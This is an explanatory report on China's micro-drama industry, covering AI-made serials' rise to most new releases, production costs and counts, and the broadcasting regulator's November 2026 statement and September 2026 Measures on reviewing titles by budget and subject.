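# China's rules for AI-made micro-dramas and its support for live-action ones

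## Micro-dramas and how AI came to make most of them

Micro-dramas are short serials that people in China watch mainly on their phones. On 5 November 2026, an official of the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), China's broadcasting regulator, restated the agency's policy of supporting micro-dramas filmed with human actors and regulating those made with artificial intelligence (AI). By then, more than nine in ten new titles were made with AI.

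A micro-drama (微短剧) tells one continuous story in episodes of less than 20 minutes. CCTV+'s *China's micro-drama market doubles in 2025, reaching nearly 700 million viewers* (2026) gives the usual length as one to three minutes, and a series can have a hundred episodes. Crews frame the picture vertically to fill a phone screen. Writers reuse a small set of plots, such as those about a domineering chief executive, a hero reborn with a second chance, a poor person who becomes rich, or a time traveller. *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Peking University study of the industry, attributes the format's rise to the phone becoming the main screen, to algorithms that quickly send viewing data back to producers, and to viewers who have only short stretches of free time and want strong emotions in them.

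Live-action dramas (真人剧), which use human actors, were already mass-produced before AI video was good enough to compete. A Xinhua report republished by the World Internet Conference describes a base in Zhengzhou with more than 50 sets on a little over 10,000 square metres. Between April 2025 and April 2026 it served more than 2,600 production teams, and a director could arrive with only a script. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the industry directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025.

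The NRTA oversees radio, television and online video. It regulates the content of micro-dramas, and since 1 September 2026 it has done so under a dedicated set of rules, the Measures. It also promotes the industry, which the national plan for 2026–2030 lists as an emerging cultural business to develop. *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang, 2026) reported the November statement, which combines the two roles. Most official figures on the sector come from Wang Xiaoliang, who heads the NRTA's department for online programmes.

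### How a free serial earns money

At first, viewers paid by the episode. In 2023, according to Huxiu's *没看过姜月初，朋友说我“有点土”* (2026), producers cut a serial into very short clips and bought space for them in the feed of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Tapping a clip took the viewer to a mini-program, a small app inside the messaging service WeChat. The first ten episodes were free. After that, with the plot at its height, each episode cost 0.5 to 3 yuan.

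Hongguo (红果) broke with this by making its whole catalogue free with advertising. Its owner, ByteDance, which also owns Douyin, had briefly tried a subscription at 10 yuan a month before formally launching Hongguo as a separate app in August 2023, but the results were middling. The free model had already worked for ByteDance's novel-reading app, Fanqie. Caixin Global's *Micro Drama Platforms Knock Down Paywalls as Viewers Lose Interest* (2025) credits Hongguo with pioneering the approach, which other platforms then adopted. They include Kuaishou, a short-video app, and older services for full-length series, such as Tencent Video, iQiyi and Youku.

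Under the free model, advertisers pay the platform, which gives producers a revenue share (分账) based on each title's traffic. Shi's *从“真人”到“漫人”，AI漫剧以“爽感+低成本”迅猛崛起* (2026) puts Hongguo's total payout at more than 100 million yuan in June 2024 and more than 500 million a month by the following spring. DoNews' *红果短剧掀了所有人的桌子* (2026) puts the app's advertising income at about 20 billion yuan. Hongguo also attracted viewers with small cash rewards for watching, a practice that platforms must end by the end of 2026.

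Promotion is the other large cost. Producers, platforms and specialist agencies pay to push clips of a new title into people's feeds, mostly in the first days after release. A screenwriter in Leiphone's *AI 短剧日产 1500 部* said that if a title has not taken off within three days, ad buyers move their money to the next one. AI has made the pictures cheap, but Huxiu estimates that promotion makes up 70% of the total cost of releasing an AI title.

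### Lifelike dramas and comic dramas

AI entered the industry as a cheap way to make fantasy. In July 2024 Kuaishou released a serial of five three-minute episodes for which AI tools produced the script, storyboard and soundtrack. Its director, Chen Kun, told Caixin Global in *With AI, China's New Hit Dramas Are Virtually Writing Themselves* (2024) that AI had cut time and cost by more than 75%, and that the work took two months instead of six. The serial quickly drew more than 52 million views.

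Much of the work that followed was cruder. At the start of 2026, many newcomers were making narrated comics, in which an AI voice tells the story over drawings. According to Huxiu's *仅仅半年，6亿人“中毒”AI短剧* (2026), that business collapsed when the platform cut the revenue-share multiplier for narrated comics to 1 and raised the multiplier for lifelike dramas to 60.

AI lifelike dramas (AI仿真人剧) use generated characters that look like filmed people, while AI comic dramas (AI漫剧) use drawn or 3D-animated ones. Chinese reporters sometimes use 漫剧 for both, so a figure for "comic dramas" may include lifelike titles.

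Creators say viewers stopped turning away from lifelike dramas after two video models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, made generated people look close enough to filmed ones. According to Shi, an AI lifelike drama beat the leading live-action title on Hongguo for the first time on 5 April 2026, with a popularity score of 89.23 million against 78 million. Within four months, lifelike dramas' share of AI dramas' popularity rose from just over 10% to a peak of 60%. Since July, traffic has shifted towards 3D comics. One creator attributed this to their avoiding the uncanny valley, the unease that an almost-human face provokes.

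The two styles also suit different stories. Young women who like city romances and costume love stories can move from live action to lifelike dramas without much adjustment, while the comic style attracts men to tales of immortals and monsters. Zhang Peng, a cultural researcher whom Jiang interviewed, said that fantasy and time travel depend on visual effects, which AI supplies cheaply. The broker Huafu Securities, whose October report appears in 财联社's *20万一部，字节在红果“悬赏”AI剧* (2026), puts women at 61–68% of the live-action audience and men at 62% of the audience for AI comic dramas. It concludes that comic dramas are attracting new viewers more than they are taking viewers from live action. That may be true of comic dramas, but lifelike dramas compete with live action for the same romance viewers.

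### From script to finished episode

Production begins with a script, and at this stage AI has mainly increased the number of scripts writers are expected to produce. A screenwriter interviewed by Leiphone used to spend a month polishing one script, but handed in four a month during the busiest part of early 2026. The screenwriter estimated that a script written by hand can score 90 or even 100 out of 100, while one written with AI seldom scores above 80, but said the boss preferred four scripts at 80 to one at 100. According to TechNode, platforms have tuned language models for short drama and have their own software that uses data on viewers' behaviour to tighten a script's pacing. A producer told Huxiu that something new now has to happen every 30 seconds or every four shots.

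Teams next make pictures of the characters, rooms and props. A video model generates only a few seconds at a time, and without a fixed reference the hero's face can change from one episode to the next. Teams therefore build libraries of standard characters, scenes and objects and reuse them. The platforms' character-consistency software also helps keep a face consistent. The drawback of reuse is that regular viewers will see the same handsome face in unrelated serials.

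The director then breaks the script into a list of shots, with the lighting and camera movement for each, and decides the pace of the editing and the style of music in advance. A mediocre director on a film set can rely on the camera operator, the lighting crew and the assistant director, but a director making an AI drama has nobody to rely on. A director with nine years' experience told Leiphone that an amateur now lasts less than a week on a production.

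Video models cannot work directly from a script, so the shot list goes to a prompt worker, or 抽卡师. The Chinese term means "card-drawer" and comes from the lucky draws in mobile games. The prompt worker expands a line such as "he looks at the other person" into a detailed description of expression and bearing, then runs it through the model until an acceptable shot comes out. The newest models follow instructions closely, which has made prompts longer, and a 15-second shot can need one the length of a short essay. In an example from Huxiu, the prompt for a viral clip of a cat with a gun describes seconds zero to two (cold stare, tight jaw, fur stirring with each breath) and then seconds two to four (pupils shrink, brow creases).

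Industry participants told Xinhua in April that more than 90% of generated footage was usable. In October the director Leiphone interviewed said that an experienced worker needs two or three tries to generate a shot and a weak one needs seven or eight, which more than doubles the cost of the shot. Both accounts can be true if "usable" means free of gross defects and a director asks for more than that. The director's account is more specific and better explains why companies employ so many prompt workers.

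Dialogue makes lifelike dramas harder to produce than narrated comics. In a narrated comic, the voice-over can report that two people had a furious row. In a lifelike drama, the characters have to act it out, so the team must generate the dialogue and match expression, gaze and gesture to it. Small facial movements were still a weak point early in the year. Panda Shorts' *Tech Chooses for Us, But We Crave Aliveness* (2026), from China Radio International, put the share of works with convincing ones at under 5% in February, though the models have improved since.

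Finally, an editor joins the shots and adds the music, often with Jianying, ByteDance's editing program. Before the formal review, the platform's software scans the video for repeated AI faces, visual defects and material that may infringe someone's rights. The founder of one Beijing studio told Leiphone that a team can end up paying ByteDance at nearly every step, by generating its video with Seedance, editing it in Jianying, releasing it on Hongguo and promoting it through the company's advertising system.

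Some tools are meant to replace most of these people. According to GMT8 Press, ByteDance has an AI agent that turns a 100,000-word script into a finished drama with one click. But the teams in Huxiu's and Leiphone's reporting still rely on people to control the plot, direct the shots and throw out bad takes, and the creators say that AI misreads complicated emotion in a text. Making a drama now takes fewer people, though. A core team of three made *Wanyao Tulu Zhuan* (万妖图录传), the biggest AI hit of 2026, and released twelve seasons in about half a year.

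### What a title costs

The business outlet LatePost reported in November that a team with off-the-shelf tools can make an AI comic drama for as little as 500 yuan a minute, about a tenth of the cost of live action (cited in Yun, 2026, *红果收紧中小短剧保底补贴*). At that rate, an 80-minute title would cost 40,000 yuan, or about $6,000, compared with about 400,000 yuan for live action.

Figures for whole titles fit this fairly well. Leiphone's screenwriter put the total for an AI drama at about 50,000 yuan, with up to 10,000 for the script and 20,000 to 40,000 for production. A local official in Zhengzhou told Xinhua that a 100-episode live-action series costs 300,000 to 800,000 yuan. Huafu Securities puts AI comic dramas at 50,000 to 240,000 yuan and live action at 500,000 to 800,000, a narrower gap at the top of the range. High-quality titles of both kinds cost more, but the ratio is still roughly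 one to ten. Huxiu gives about 100,000 yuan for an AI title, and Leiphone's screenwriter gave 1 million to 1.5 million for a live-action one.

GMT8 Press is the outlier, with costs of 1,000 to 2,500 yuan a minute for AI and 50,000 to 100,000 yuan an episode for live action. At that price, a hundred live-action episodes would cost at least 5 million yuan, six times the top of the Zhengzhou range. Those figures must be for much more lavish productions, and they don't show what an ordinary micro-drama costs.

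Prices have kept falling. By December, according to Huxiu's *监管落地前夜，红果和短剧公司站在了十字路口* (2026), some contractors were quoting 200 to 300 yuan a minute or less, and 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for a complete title. An employee of a leading company said that at these prices contractors have hardly anything left after paying for computing and wages. A delayed release or a failed review can turn such a job into a loss. Computing costs have also risen, and a producer told Huxiu in September that they had quintupled in five months.

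### How many titles, and who counted them

The NRTA counted 33,000 new micro-dramas in 2025. It has given two running totals for 2026. Wang announced the first on 17 September, as reported in Gao's *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom* (2026) and Xinhua's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026). The second, for January to October, appears in Huxiu's December article. Two more counts, with no named compiler, come from TechNode and from the business outlet 36Kr, as cited in ifeng's *5个人里4个在看AI内容，红果员工：通吃男女老少，就是一款国民App* (2026).

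| Period in 2026 | New titles | AI share | Reported by | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | about 122,000 (AI titles only) | over 95% | ifeng, from 36Kr | not named |
| January–June | 367,000 | over 74% | TechNode | not named |
| January–August | about 430,000 | over 90% | Gao; Xinhua | NRTA |
| January–October | nearly 550,000 | over 94% | Huxiu | NRTA |

TechNode's AI share for the first half, more than 74%, does not fit with the others. It does match TechNode's own statement that more than 1,500 AI dramas came out each day, which makes about 272,000 over 181 days, or 74% of 367,000. But that leaves some 95,000 titles made without AI in six months, while the NRTA's August figures allow for at most 43,000 in eight months and its October figures for at most 33,000 in ten. Since a running total cannot shrink, TechNode's figures must come from a different set of titles or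 a narrower definition of an AI drama, unless "more than 74%" means something close to 90%. The NRTA's definition seems broad, since Gao quotes Wang as referring to titles "produced using AI technologies", which could include serials that mix generated and filmed material. Huxiu's October article puts the first-half share at over 95%, in line with the NRTA.

A live-action producer told Huxiu that Hongguo had been adding about 100 live-action titles a day, out of a total of no more than 2,000. This is one person's estimate for one app, but it means around one title in twenty was live-action, which is close to the official share. The NRTA's "over 94%" is the best figure available.

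The totals themselves deserve more caution. Neither Gao nor Xinhua explains whether a new season counts as a new title. If it does, *Wanyao Tulu Zhuan* alone would account for twelve. Counts for Douyin also vary widely. Xinhua cited the data firm DataEye's count of about 50,000 new AI titles on Douyin in March. Shi cited the firm's count of 23,746 on Douyin Group's platforms in June, even though that was up 62% on May.

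If the official numbers are even roughly right, nearly all the growth since 2025 comes from AI titles. The numbers alone do not show that live-action titles have decreased. The upper limit of 33,000 titles without AI in ten months equals the total output of all kinds in 2025, so the true number could be well below last year's or close to it.

Most of the new titles attract few viewers. Huxiu reports that 0.47% of AI dramas reach 100 million plays, and the screenwriter in Leiphone's report put the hit rate at about four in a thousand. AI dramas' share of releases is therefore a poor guide to their share of viewing.

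### Audience and market

The official audience count grew from nearly 700 million people in 2025 to more than 800 million in September 2026, and Xinhua's *China to step up regulation on micro-dramas with vulgar, harmful content* (2026) reported more than 850 million in December. The December figure is for "cumulative users", which presumably includes people who watched once and never came back. The research firm QuestMobile measures monthly use and gets lower numbers. Its *2026短剧行业洞察报告* (2026) reports 718 million users for February, with 335 million on dedicated micro-drama apps. By August the apps had 467 million monthly users, up 77.6% in a year, according to Yang's *QuestMobile 2026全景生态流量秋季报告* (2026).

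Most micro-drama viewers use Hongguo. It had 430 million users in September, ahead of ByteDance's AI chatbot Doubao, which had 419 million, according to QuestMobile's autumn report, as summarised in ifeng's *红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (2026). Yun adds that more than 200 million people opened Hongguo on an average day that month and spent 166 minutes each on it. The four big services for full-length series had about 155 million daily users combined in July.

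Estimates put the market at 37.4 billion yuan in 2023 (Huxiu), 50.5 billion in 2024 (Caixin Global) and more than 100 billion in 2025 (the NRTA). Zhang and colleagues expect it to reach 200 billion in 2026. Estimates for AI comic dramas conflict. Huafu Securities puts them at 22 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026 and above 40 billion for the year. Shi cites a forecast from Ocean Engine, ByteDance's advertising arm, of only 22 billion for the whole year, and that covers all comic dramas, not just those made with AI. Either one of these figures is badly wrong or they measure different things.

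According to ifeng's summary of a November report by 36Kr, time spent on AI dramas on Hongguo overtook time spent on live-action ones in the first half of 2026. 36Kr also reported that, of every five users, two watch AI lifelike dramas, two watch 3D comics and one watches live action. The summary cites no measuring firm for either claim, and the only person it quotes in support is a Hongguo employee.

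The rankings make 36Kr's claim believable, but the crossover on Hongguo probably came late in the half-year. On 20 May, comic dramas held four of the top ten places in the app's most-played list. In the second week of July, AI titles took seven of the top ten places in its popularity ranking, and on 7 September the most-played list had no live-action titles in its top ten. DataEye's figures for Douyin Group show a more abrupt change, from one AI comic drama among the 50 fastest-growing titles in May to 29 in June. Rankings cover only the hits, and viewing of the thousands of smaller titles may have shifted sooner, but it is safer to read 36Kr's claim as a rough date for the crossover than as a total for all six months.

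## The regulator's statement of 5 November 2026

The NRTA official spoke in Beijing, at the micro-drama forum of a national conference on high-quality broadcasting (中国广播电视精品创作大会). The agency ran the conference with the city government on 4 and 5 November. The conference also covered many other subjects, from documentaries to public-service advertising, and Beijing Daily lists nine parallel forums and six salons.

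The fullest account is Xinhua's Chinese report, *广电总局重申：扶持真人微短剧 规范AI微短剧* (2026). It identifies the speaker only as a "relevant official" (相关负责人). It also quotes remarks Wang Xiaoliang made in September, giving his post but not his name. It doesn't say whether he was also the November speaker, though he would be the obvious person to address such a forum.

Most people who saw the news that evening saw only a short extract of the speech, which two financial outlets, National Business Daily and Yicai, published two minutes apart. It contained the slogan "support live-action dramas, regulate AI dramas", followed by a passage on how AI is transforming the industry and why everyone should learn to use it, but none of the pledges. An investor who read only the extract could have taken the speech for an endorsement of AI.

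Jiang's English version in the Global Times of 8 November has different gaps. It leaves out the promise of money, algorithms and awards for live action, the official's explanation of what "regulating" AI means, the instruction on compulsive viewing, and the September press conference. It keeps the demand for full human review and the threats against copying. It also makes one claim stronger. In Xinhua's Chinese, AI cannot *completely* replace thinking (不能完全代替思考), while in the Global Times it cannot replace independent thinking.

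### The pledges

The official promised live-action dramas "real" support in three areas: funding, algorithms and awards. Xinhua reported no sums, dates or targets.

Funding lowers the producer's risk before shooting starts, and awards bring reputation afterwards. Micro-dramas have only recently become eligible for the bigger awards. In 2026 the Hundred Flowers Awards, a long-standing film prize, added a short-drama section with 15 recommended titles, according to Science and Technology Daily. The Beijing film festival and the Shanghai television festival have also begun to consider micro-dramas.

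Of the three promises, the one on algorithms probably matters most. A title's revenue share depends on its traffic, so a small change in ranking can be worth more to a producer than a grant. The NRTA is also least able to keep this promise by itself, because the platforms own the algorithms. If an AI drama holds viewers longer than a live-action one, a platform that ranks the live-action title higher gives up advertising income.

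The NRTA could already give this support through its plan for high-quality micro-dramas, issued in May and organised around five themes such as regional culture and everyday life. In September Wang said the aim was a thousand good titles in the year, which is less than 0.2% of the nearly 550,000 micro-dramas released by the end of October. The plan does not exclude AI. The supported works that the agency praised in late September included *Taohuatan Ji* (桃花潭记), which the Shanghai critic Ma Shengnan describes in *“技术平权”或是“数字泔水”* (2026) as made entirely with AI. If Ma is right, the plan rewards work that officials consider good, with a preference for live action.

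The official said that regulating AI dramas did not mean stopping their development. The aim was 稳量提质, to hold volume steady and raise quality, while respecting copyright and ethical limits. The phrase could mean a ceiling on new titles, slower growth or only a hope that producers will make fewer bad ones. The NRTA's running totals imply about 54,000 new micro-dramas a month from January to August, and about 60,000 a month in September and October. Both totals are rounded, so the increase is uncertain, but they show no sign that volume had begun to fall when the official spoke. If "steady" meant the current level, AI would still account for more than nine in ten new titles.

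The regulator ordered platforms to review everything before release, with people checking every title, and to improve their algorithms and correct "mechanisms that induce addiction". Xinhua's report doesn't name any such mechanism, but the cash rewards that Hongguo has paid viewers for watching would be an obvious candidate.

The worry about compulsive viewing covers two different problems, overspending and lost time. Phoenix TV built part of a November debate around a viewer of nearly 70 who had made almost 5,000 payments for micro-dramas in two years, totalling more than 200,000 yuan. That harm comes from the pay-per-episode model. On free apps, viewers lose time instead of money. People's Daily put average viewing at 129 minutes a day per user. A spending limit would have helped the viewer in the debate, but it doesn't stop a feed from starting the next episode automatically.

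Finally, the official pledged to keep increasing enforcement against three kinds of infringement, but announced no new penalty for them. The first is AI 洗稿 (literally "washing a manuscript"), which means using software to reword another writer's story until the copying is hard to prove. The others are pirated remakes and the use of people's faces and voices without permission.

### What was new since September

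Xinhua's headline used the word "reiterated" because Wang had already set out the NRTA's main line seven weeks earlier, on 17 September, at a press conference of the State Council Information Office, the central government's press office. ifeng has the fullest account of what he said. The NRTA repeated the line on 28 September at a progress meeting on its quality plan, which The Paper reported two days later in *广电总局：持续支持真人微短剧，引导AI剧健康规范发展* (2026).

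| | 17 September | 28 September | 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live-action dramas | "Main force" of quality work; special sections on platforms; "real money" | Continued support; officials to track how grants are spent | Funding, algorithms and awards |
| AI dramas | Encourage innovation and hold the bottom line; content labels | Guide towards "healthy" development | Steady volume, higher quality |
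| Platforms | Checks at every stage | Give good titles resources | Full human review; correct addictive design |
| Faces and voices | Platforms to insist on authorisation | Not mentioned | More enforcement against unauthorised use |

The biggest addition is the reference to algorithms. The special section for live action that Wang asked for in September helps viewers who look for it, while a change in the recommendation feed reaches everyone else. Wang also did not mention awards, the goal for AI volume or the instruction on addictive design in the September remarks on live action. Full human review goes further than Wang's "checks at every stage", although the official told platforms to "implement" it, which suggests the demand already existed.

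Officials seem to have ranked live action above AI more firmly as the summer went on. Around the start of July, Wang reviewed the season's best micro-dramas. According to Xinhua, he talked about quality and direction. Its account doesn't mention live action versus AI, but it is short, so he may have raised the matter. On 11 August Cao Xinbo, who heads the broadcasting regulator in Henan province, called for an industry driven by both "wheels", live action and AI, according to Xinhua's Henan service. Five weeks later Wang called live action the main force and AI a tool.

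At a meeting on 23 November about micro-dramas on the Long March, the NRTA again called for regulating AI and supporting live action, and added that the industry should "prevent technology from going astray", National Business Daily reported. Producers were also urged at the meeting to actively embrace new technology, according to Yicai.

### Images and lived experience

To justify putting human performers first, the official said that technology has no values of its own, only those of the people who use it. He argued that when people use AI for deepfakes, for stolen material or to pass off the fake as real, they damage the whole industry's credibility, and bad work drives out good. AI "can generate images, but cannot generate life" (能生成画面，不能生成生活), he said, so the soul of a micro-drama comes from human emotion and creation. In his view, supporting live action therefore means securing the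 central place of "human creation, human emotion and human performance".

The last step is the weak one, because creation and performance are separate. A writer who has been through a divorce can put that into a script whether an actor or a video model plays the scene. *AI短剧，站在“小径分岔的花园”* (2026), a commentary in People's Daily, argues that AI moves the creator's work from producing to choosing, which demands more of creators. Wang himself said in September that AI is a tool and people are the ones who create. If so, AI dramas are human work too, and the argument gives no reason to prefer live-action ones. It does work against careless mass production, but a live-action crew can also shoot a hundred episodes with recycled plots.

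To favour live action, one has to show that acting adds something that generated figures lack. Jiao Xiaoyu, the chairman of a production company, argued at the August event in Henan that the emotion and texture of filming real people remain irreplaceable "at this stage", which leaves open the possibility that AI could replace them later. Jiao's company makes live-action titles for Hongguo, so it has an interest in the argument. The actress Wang Xiaoyi, whom Beijing News interviewed after the November conference, took a milder view. She said AI could build grander images but not entirely replace human emotion, and she hoped for a combination of the two.

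A better argument for support is that producers may abandon live action simply because AI costs so much less, even where viewers would rather watch actors, and that crews and performers who leave the trade are hard to bring back. This argument doesn't depend on what AI can express. The official came close to it when he warned of bad work driving out good, but he was talking about fakes and infringement, not cheap AI dramas in general.

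Zhang Peng, the cultural researcher in Jiang's article, instead thinks AI dramas could become a category of their own, with markets in customised advertising, interactive stories and spin-offs from existing characters and worlds. For actors, this would change the division of labour more than it would replace human performance. On this view, it doesn't matter whether AI can generate life, since viewers don't think less of a cartoon because its hero has never lived.

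Some evidence supports him. The actor Yin Jiaxuan told Jiang that audiences can tell the two forms apart and that each has its own viewers. Ma writes that one AI lifelike drama, *The Girl Who Was Laid Off* (被裁掉的女孩), had passed 220 million plays on a single platform by the end of July, and that its virtual heroine was appearing in advertisements. Ma expects AI drama to become an art form as distinct as film or television, but admits that most current titles are formulaic and that only a few of the many released become hits.

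The niches Zhang lists are small, whereas AI already makes almost all new micro-dramas. His account fits AI comic dramas much better than lifelike ones, which compete with live action for the same viewers. For lifelike dramas, "a new category" describes the production method more than the product, and an actor who loses a part to a generated face has still been replaced.

NRTA officials don't consistently treat AI as a mere assistant either. At the same conference and on the same day as the micro-drama forum, Zhou Yixi, deputy head of the agency's television-drama department, opened a salon on AI and film hosted by iQiyi. She said AI had grown from an auxiliary tool into a creative force that could produce long-form video independently and reach mainstream television screens, as reported in 视听中国's *中国广播电视精品创作大会AI赋能创作沙龙举办 共议AI与影视深度融合的产业跃迁* (2026). She added that it gave stories nobody could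 previously afford to film a chance to be made. The two departments face different problems, which may explain the contrast. Full-length AI series are still rare enough to be achievements, whereas thousands of AI micro-dramas arrive every day.

Exports further complicate the argument. In September Wang called AI a "new engine" for keeping China's lead abroad, and in November the official said AI was improving overseas distribution, among other things. He Biao, the NRTA's deputy head, said China had more than 80% of the overseas micro-drama market. Xinhua illustrated the policy with the example of Li Ruoqie, a producer whose team entered North America in May and had finished eight productions by mid-September. One of them, an AI drama about vampires, had more than 15 million views on TikTok. Li said such stories suit American tastes and cost far less than live action.

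One can reconcile this with the speech, since a vampire romance needs little lived experience. The officials seem to want live-action dramas for prestige and AI-made ones for cheap volume and foreign sales. That is a coherent industrial policy, but it conflicts with the claim that human performance is the soul of the form, unless the claim applies only to the dramas that officials hope will win prizes.

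### How a speech takes effect

A speech by an NRTA official is not law in China. The agency can make binding rules, such as the Measures, but it has to issue them formally. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules can create a penalty, so nobody can fine a platform just for ignoring what an official said at a forum. Some of the official's demands, such as the one on faces used without consent, are enforceable because earlier rules already cover them. No existing rule appears to back the demands for "steady volume" or for a preference in the algorithm.

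Platforms listen anyway, because the same agency supervises them, oversees the approval of their titles and can order removals. They also report to it in person, which gives them good reason to make progress. At the meeting on 28 September, according to The Paper, Hongguo and iQiyi described how the NRTA's supported titles had been performing on their services. Officials from Guangxi, Henan and Liaoning reported on their projects and how they had used their funds. The main platforms were then told to give good titles resources, and the provinces were told to promote them locally.

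Henan is promoting quality micro-dramas without a new law. Three months after the NRTA issued its quality plan, the province announced its own version at the August event, with targets of 100 quality micro-dramas a year and another 100 released overseas. It also published a guide for producers applying to its micro-drama fund. Hongguo helped run the event and joined the regulator in a public call for scripts.

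Henan, however, was following a written plan with themes and a timetable for reporting back. The November remarks on algorithms and AI volume were backed by no plan as specific. A platform could change its ranking, pay for a few hundred live-action titles or add a tab to its home page, and describe any of these as support.

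## The Measures on micro-dramas in force since September 2026

The National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA) adopted the Measures for the Development and Administration of Micro-Dramas (微短剧发展管理办法) on 27 July 2026, and they took effect on 1 September. The full text appears in the NRTA's *9月1日起，《微短剧发展管理办法》正式施行* (2026). The Measures are binding on producers and platforms, and deal mostly with who must approve a title before a platform can show it. None of Articles 1 to 49 mentions live-action drama, and only Article 34 mentions AI. The NRTA treats AI-made and live-action dramas differently in a separate notice, which sets the budgets at which state review begins.

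DoNews, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that the Measures are China's first departmental rule devoted to micro-dramas and that they outrank the earlier guidance.

The Measures apply to micro-dramas shown to the public in China on any screen, including phones, televisions, car displays and wearable devices. They do not seem to cover serials released only to American viewers, so an export title such as Li Ruoqie's vampire drama would need no licence under them unless someone also wanted to show it in China.

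### Earlier rules

The NRTA had run a three-tier system for two years before the June draft, although Caixin's *China Proposes New Rules for Booming Micro-Drama Industry* (2026) described the draft as introducing one. The Xinhua reporter Wang Peng (2025) traced the system to a notice the agency issued on 5 February 2024 and published only a year later. The NRTA had begun to tighten its supervision in 2022. One of its officials explained that the boom had produced dramas with skewed values and too many copies of the same story.

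The notice sorted micro-dramas into "key", "ordinary" and "other". Every micro-drama needed a distribution licence or a completed filing, whether viewers found it on a video app, in a mini-program or through a paid clip. Sixth Tone's *China’s Ultrashort Dramas Must Now Clear Official Review* presented tiered review as a new regulation, but it seems to describe this older notice.

According to Xinmin Weekly (2025), the system took effect in June 2024. The NRTA handled key dramas, which had budgets above 1 million yuan. Provincial regulators handled dramas with budgets between 300,000 and 1 million yuan, and platforms handled the rest. These thresholds applied to every micro-drama, however it was made.

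In December 2024 the NRTA added instructions on titles. Global Times' *China strengthens review process for micro-drama titles* (2024) summarised them as an effort to get rid of sensational and vulgar titles. Xinmin Weekly reported that the problem was worst among mini-program dramas, whose producers chose titles to make paid promotion more effective. In January 2025 the agency put the Measures on its list of ten main tasks, according to Global Times' *China to formulate micro-drama management regulations to assure industry prosperity* (2025). The Measures took another year and a half to finish. Zhang Qiannan, in *China drafts micro-drama rules as users hit 696 million*, reported that the new rules would strengthen the legal basis for overseeing the sector.

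In the last change before the Measures, the NRTA set separate budget thresholds for AI dramas on 25 June 2026, one day after publishing the draft. The thresholds, which applied from 1 July, were 800,000 yuan for a "key" AI drama and 300,000 yuan for an "ordinary" one. In its notice, which Xinhua published, the agency said that AI had considerably lowered production costs.

### The three categories

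The Measures renamed the old levels Category One, Two and Three. Article 5 describes their budgets only as "relatively large", "relatively modest" and "low", and leaves the NRTA to set the amounts. The agency did so in a notice of 17 August, which DoNews published in full.

| | Category One | Category Two | Category Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live-action budget | 3 million yuan or more | 1 million to under 3 million | Under 1 million |
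| AI budget | 800,000 yuan or more | 300,000 to under 800,000 | Under 300,000 |
| Subject | Any; special subjects belong here at every budget | General only | General only |
| Before production | Filing with the regulator; NRTA publishes the title and producer | Filing where the province has rules for it | No state filing |
| Before release | Provincial regulator or NRTA reviews the finished work and issues a licence | Provincial regulator or NRTA reviews it; approval document follows | Platform reviews it and assigns a programme number |

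The special subjects are politics, military affairs, diplomacy, national security, the Communist Party's "united front" work with non-Party groups, ethnic affairs, religion, justice and policing. A title belongs in Category One if its main plot involves any of them.

The budget thresholds are stricter for AI in absolute terms. A serial with a budget of 500,000 yuan needs the regulator's approval if it is mainly AI-generated, but only the platform's if it has human actors. Relative to production costs, however, the thresholds are more lenient on AI, because an AI drama costs about a tenth as much to make and the AI thresholds are between a quarter and a third of the live-action ones. A high-quality live-action title usually costs enough to fall into Category Two, while a high-quality AI title costs far less than the Category Two threshold and needs only a platform's approval. To allow for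 the full difference in cost, the NRTA would have had to start Category Two at about 100,000 yuan for AI.

The budget at which a live-action drama needs state review rose from 300,000 yuan to 1 million some time between Xinmin Weekly's report of January 2025 and the August notice. The equivalent threshold for AI dramas is still 300,000. Under the old thresholds, a typical live-action series from Zhengzhou would have gone to the provincial regulator, but now the platform can approve it. The higher threshold is probably the most useful part of the new system for ordinary live-action producers.

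The August notice classifies a title as live-action if it is "mainly" human performance and as AI if it is "mainly" AI-generated, but doesn't say whether to measure this by minutes, shots or spending. The classification matters most for budgets from 800,000 yuan to just under 1 million, where a live-action title is in Category Three and an AI one in Category One. Someone with a 900,000-yuan serial, half of it shot on a set and half generated, has good reason to call it live-action. The same test applies to interactive dramas, in which viewers choose between branches of the plot.

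"Investment" is also undefined. If it included promotion, which Huxiu puts at 70% of the cost of releasing an AI title, a serial that cost 100,000 yuan to make would have a total budget of about 333,000 yuan and move into Category Two. Producers spend promotion money after the review, so "investment" probably excludes it.

### A fantasy serial, a police serial and a bigger budget

Suppose a studio plans an AI fantasy serial in 80 one-minute episodes. Beijing Youth Daily's *微短剧有了统一“身份证”* (2026) puts the cost of a mid-range AI comic drama at 800 to 1,200 yuan a minute, so the serial would cost 64,000 to 96,000 yuan. It belongs in Category Three because fantasy is a general subject and the budget is well under 300,000 yuan.

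Under the Measures, the studio can begin without filing anything with the state. Once the serial is finished, the platform reviews it, gives it a programme number and reports the number and the title's details through the regulator's online system. If the studio wants to release the serial on both Hongguo and Kuaishou, each platform must review its own version and issue its own number. A platform that later shows the serial again must repeat the review.

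The opening must display the title and programme number, and the writer and director need a prominent credit at the start of the first episode or the end of the last. Every episode must carry an AI notice. The reviewer also checks the story against Article 25, which lists banned content. The list includes promoting superstition, and a cautious reviewer could read that broadly enough to object to a tale about immortals. The ban on promoting money worship and extravagance is a bigger risk for the many serials about rich chief executives.

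An 80,000-yuan serial whose hero is a detective in a modern police force has to go through the same process as a live-action production costing 3 million yuan, because policing is a special subject.

The studio must hold a general licence to produce radio and television programmes, or work with a company that has one. NRTA Order No. 15, from June 2025, simplified this requirement by abolishing a second licence for television dramas. Before production, the applicant submits a form and a synopsis to the provincial regulator, which may consult other authorities where it considers this necessary. For a police story, it would presumably consult the police. The NRTA then checks the application and publishes the title and the company's name.

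From that point the studio must follow the story it filed, and it must file again if it changes how it defines the main characters or the direction of the plot. When the serial is finished, the studio submits a complete copy with sound, subtitles and time codes, and the regulator has 20 days to decide, 10 of them for expert review. If the regulator refuses, it must give its reasons in writing. The studio can revise the serial in response to comments, but it can't submit a pending or refused application to a regulator in another province.

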